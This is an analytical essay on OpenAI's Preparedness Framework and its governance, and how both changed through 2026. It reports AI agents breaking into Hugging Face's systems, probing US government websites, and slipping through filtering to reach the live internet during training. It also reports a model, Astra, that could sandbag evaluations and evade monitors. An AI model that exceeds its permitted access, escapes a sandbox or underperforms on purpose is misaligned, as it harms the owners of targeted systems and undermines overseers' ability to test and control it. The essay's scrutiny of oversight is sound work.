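Akash proposed the smaller change of giving the SAG chair and the head of the Preparedness team each a veto. Akash argued that if either of them sees an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe from a model, that is a good reason not to build or release it, even if the CEO believes it is safe.

A reader replied that this was less obvious than it seemed, because a company would choose different people for jobs that came with a veto. OpenAI might be willing to appoint a cautious, independent expert who could only try to persuade, but prefer someone more compliant if the post could block a product. The expert would at least spot problems, while the compliant appointee might never see a reason to use the veto.

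This is a good objection to Akash's proposal as it stands, because OpenAI's leadership makes the appointments. The objection would be much weaker if the board chose the SAG chair instead of only being consulted.

SaferAI suggested adding people from outside the company to the SAG to reduce its blind spots, and Mowshowitz liked the same idea. Outsiders would also depend less on the CEO for their careers, although under the framework the CEO would still choose them.

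### A friendly board and a powerful partner

Gizmodo doubted that the new directors would ever use their power. It said the directors who had left were mostly AI safety researchers and advocates, while the new ones were "big fans of Altman" with backgrounds in politics and business. "Big fan" is a poor description of D'Angelo, who had been on the board that fired Altman. Gizmodo's stronger point was that Microsoft and almost the whole staff had just shown they would side with Altman against the board. Directors who block a valuable product therefore risk another revolt, whatever they think of the CEO.

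Stein-Perlman also asked about Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner. If OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft, and Microsoft was free to release them, even an excellent framework would not stop a dangerous model from being released. One commenter replied that the companies' deal did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and that OpenAI might declare it had reached AGI before any model became an existential danger.

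Nobody could be sure whether a model would become dangerous before it became capable enough to end Microsoft's rights to it. A model might be very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at most paid work, in which case Microsoft would keep its rights. The closest OpenAI's framework came to addressing this was listing "alerting distribution partners" as a possible mitigation, which is much weaker than a right to stop Microsoft.

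### The Safety and Security Committee

Altman's position grew stronger in the months after the framework came out. He rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors, after an investigation into the events of November found no wrongdoing. Mowshowitz thought Altman was firmly back in control of the company. As far as he could tell, the three new directors had no technical understanding of AI and no known opinions on its safety. But they had no known strong ties to Altman either, so he did not think Altman would obviously control the board in another crisis.

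In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise it, and OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of the four directors leading the committee. He was still a member that summer, when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman, the CEO, was therefore helping advise the board on safety decisions, including his own decisions that the board might need to reverse.

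That changed in September 2024, when Altman left the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The committee also gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

This partly met the reviewers' demand for a veto. A group of directors could now hold a model back without Altman's agreement or a vote of the full board, but the people closest to the evidence still could not. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI kept the SAG as an advisory body whose recommendations leadership may reject, and gave the committee "oversight of these decisions".

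The committee's power became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing the change. Under the California agreement, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to that authority.

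Formally, then, OpenAI's releases can now be vetoed, and the company cannot quietly abolish that veto. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he was cautiously optimistic. He thought some of the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, but might turn out to be just "words on paper".

### Has anyone used the power?

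The best evidence comes from Kolter, who chairs the committee and testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

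The committee's delays are only modest evidence against the prediction that the directors would never act, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why. If Altman agreed to wait when asked, that also doesn't show whether the committee could stop a release he was determined to make. There is no publicly known case of the board or the committee reversing a decision by Altman under the framework.

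The best-known delays, in 2026, seem to have come from the company's management and researchers. In August, OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026) explain its eventual decision to release the model. They cover the tests and safeguards at length but mention no decision by the board or the committee.

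Later in September OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). This gives some support to the reader who thought that persuasion could work without a veto. But OpenAI announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure over safety, so that pressure may also have influenced the decision.

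Not For Private Gain also doubted that the committee could properly oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to supporting them. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier security failures before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Mowshowitz had asked in 2023 how OpenAI would keep its directors informed, and on this evidence the question remains unanswered.

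The group also worried about the nonprofit board's independence. Every member except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit was supposed to control. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

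Christiano is not the kind of director Gizmodo had worried about. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that he held no OpenAI equity.

Some of those readers doubted that the job carried much power. One warned that a company can ignore its governance mechanisms. Another thought the power to delay a release would be a very good sign about OpenAI's governance but would not prevent an extinction-level threat, because most of the danger comes from training a model and running it internally. Under the 2023 framework, the board could reverse any of the leadership's decisions, including a decision to continue training. The California agreement mentions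 halting only in connection with releases, and OpenAI has not disclosed how far the committee's authority extends beyond them.

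## Did OpenAI keep to the framework?

Nobody outside OpenAI could make the company follow its framework in 2023. OpenAI wrote the rules, judged its own compliance, and could change the rules with the CEO's approval. OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document" in a progress report on its voluntary commitments, and rewrote it two months later.

Mowshowitz thought the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit, because a company could meet every safety requirement as a formality and remain just as dangerous. When a member of the Preparedness team boasted that OpenAI would "ship so hard on safety", Mowshowitz replied that he wasn't ready to describe it that way.

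The Federation of American Scientists shared the worry. It added that one company's promises do little about risks that build up from many companies' systems, much as one firm's emissions don't explain sea level rise. It also warned that a company that looks careful may make lawmakers feel less need to act. The Federation still thought the promises demanded enough of OpenAI to show that it was serious, but it didn't think they could replace public policy, which governments can enforce.

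Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post opened prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. One commenter proposed asking whether, by some date, OpenAI would publicly pause a model's development or release because the model had scored High or Critical. The answer became fairly clear in August 2026, by which time OpenAI had changed many of the rules.

### The promises of 2023

OpenAI never promised to publish its scorecards. Mowshowitz wished it had, and the Federation pointed out that Anthropic had promised to share test results where possible. OpenAI has still done more than its framework required. When it renamed the scorecards Capabilities Reports in April 2025, it said it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier release.

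When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, at least when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. This matters for a policy that depends on tests to reveal what a model can do. OpenAI added that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security restrictions.

The promise to test at every doubling of effective compute is harder to check, because OpenAI doesn't usually disclose how much compute it uses to train a model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to test every frontier model it planned to release, and any agent that substantially advanced the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff would use it. OpenAI would test a model partway through training only if its forecasts suggested the unfinished model might pose a severe risk.

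OpenAI noted in the same document that new reasoning methods could give models abilities with less training than before. That makes compute a worse guide to when to test, but it is not a good reason to test less often during training.

OpenAI also weakened its promise to test versions of a model fine-tuned for misuse. It now tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to test a model whose weights it plans to release. The tests are meant to match the access an attacker would have. But someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model, which ChatGPT users can't do, so these tests may understate the danger of a stolen model.

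To its credit, OpenAI now treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities. In July 2026, its staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when they saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI promised in 2023 that qualified outsiders would audit its scorecard evaluations, at intervals chosen by the SAG or when the leadership or board asked. Stein-Perlman wanted a stronger commitment. Mowshowitz thought such promises worked if a company meant them but were otherwise easy to ignore. The 2025 version made outside evaluation one of several kinds of extra evidence that the SAG could request.

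The closest thing to the promised audits came in November 2026, nearly three years after the framework, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI included Transluce even though it had said in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it.

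OpenAI also planned safety drills, at least yearly, to rehearse for emergencies and test its decisions under business pressure. It didn't promise to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the drills took place. In July 2026 it had a real emergency, when agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that until then the company had monitored its riskiest training runs but not every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards OpenAI adopted a rule that a good drill might have produced earlier. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

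In 2023 the Preparedness team, which was responsible for much of this work, was separate from OpenAI's Safety Systems team. By December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, Madry's old title, to work within Safety Systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

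### What OpenAI changed in 2025

According to OpenAI, its promise not to release a model rated above Medium had barely restricted it by April 2025, because its evaluations had found that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It then dropped the rule as more capable models approached.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, although Mowshowitz had asked for finer levels. It also removed the second score after mitigation. For a model rated High, the SAG now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI can release the model without first getting its score down to Medium.

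Under the new approach, OpenAI's staff must write a report for each release that needs safeguards, listing the ways the harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works and the risk that remains. This addresses Wentworth's worry about training until the warning stops better than rerunning the same tests and recording a lower score would. But when Stein-Perlman reviewed the new version on AI Lab Watch, his website about AI companies' safety practices, he found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

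OpenAI also rewrote the thresholds, and in cybersecurity it made almost exactly the change Mowshowitz had asked for. In 2023, one route to Critical required a model to break "all software projects". It now requires a model to break only "many hardened real-world critical systems". Stein-Perlman still thought the Critical level sounded extremely high. He also found the High level vague, and worried that because it requires a model to automate attacks, it would miss one that greatly helped human hackers. He was less worried about hacking and biological misuse in general, because OpenAI can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and he expected people to notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed it on a large scale.

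Mowshowitz had complained that High and Critical overlapped for biology and chemistry. OpenAI separated them by keeping help for novices at High and reserving Critical for helping experts create highly dangerous new threats. This also loosened the standard, because a model that lets anyone make a known weapon was Critical in 2023 but would now be only High. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. It said it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

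Model autonomy changed the most. OpenAI kept only AI self-improvement as a tracked category and made self-replication and resisting shutdown a research category. A model is now Critical in self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The second test is admirably specific but gives a late warning, because after three months at that pace OpenAI would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and hopes the first will give earlier warning.

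Akash and Stein-Perlman had both worried about OpenAI using dangerous models internally, and OpenAI has partly addressed their concern. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must now have safeguards against the model acting on its own aims before using it internally on a large scale. But if a model is rated High in self-improvement, the case Akash feared most, OpenAI automatically requires only better security.

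The press paid more attention to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) put the change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it already banned using its products for political manipulation.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society had to respond too, but didn't think that excused OpenAI. Even the output of OpenAI's own o3 called the argument unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. Mowshowitz pointed back to the 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a model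 that writes good op-eds, but it's hard to see why a model that met the Critical definition could not cause severe harm.

In May 2026 OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation as a risk, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet laws in California and the European Union. This partly achieves the public policy that the Federation wanted, but the Preparedness Framework is still voluntary where it goes further than the law.

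The last big change allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The Federation thought even that could undermine the company's other promises, because Anthropic could always point to someone it considered reckless. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI, whose exception doesn't require an emergency. The condition about staying more protective does prevent two companies from taking turns undercutting each other, since they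 can't both be the safer one. But it's easy to be more protective than a third company that releases a dangerous model with no safeguards.

### Astra and the pauses of 2026

The 2025 version remains in force. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it rated a later one, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High too. Astra, which came after that, could be rated Critical. On 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. As Axios reported, the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards.

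The commenter had asked whether OpenAI would ever publicly pause because of a model's score. About two years and eight months later, the answer was yes, if a score that OpenAI couldn't rule out counts.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the 2025 version required. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI updated the framework, and OpenAI let some work on the model continue.

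In OpenAI's defence, it announced controls on 7 August, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If those controls were the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified it in time and had to stop only the work that didn't meet it. That is a fair reading of the framework's wording, but it fits its purpose less well, because a standard is set in advance so that nobody has to set it when a valuable model is already at stake. Mowshowitz had warned in 2023 that, when deciding whether to continue development, "it is easy to fool oneself in the moment".

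On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI justified the rating by citing Astra's ability to break into "many well-protected systems", which closely follows the threshold it had lowered in 2025. That ability alone would not have met the 2023 threshold, though Astra might have met it by planning and carrying out new attacks when given a broad goal.

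OpenAI released Astra two days later and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other safeguards for requests the model didn't refuse. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra scored Medium with its safeguards in place, which is roughly the level of a tool that makes skilled hackers twice as fast. OpenAI no longer publishes such a score, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra would have met that requirement.

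The other pauses had less to do with the framework.

| When | What OpenAI paused | Main reason | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Apparently not |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra without the stricter security | A possible Critical rating | Yes |
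| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in and the Astra results | In part |
| About 25 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached the live internet | Apparently not |

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and at first gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons. On 1 September it mentioned only the break-in. Condon dates the halt to July, before OpenAI had the Astra results, which also suggests that the break-in was the main cause. The break-in, which did not involve Astra, showed what agents might do without permission, whereas the framework's rules depend mostly on how capable a model is. Two of the abilities that seem most relevant, acting alone over long tasks and undermining safeguards, were only research categories, and OpenAI had set no level for either that would stop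 training.

The September pause began after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on 20 September, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering. OpenAI explained its decision by pointing to its safety case, a written argument for why the training was safe, which had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI first stopped only that run, and about five days later extended the pause to its other most capable models.

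Outside pressure may also have played a part. Condon reported that OpenAI announced the wider pause while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and hours after it disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. President Trump, however, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which still dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.
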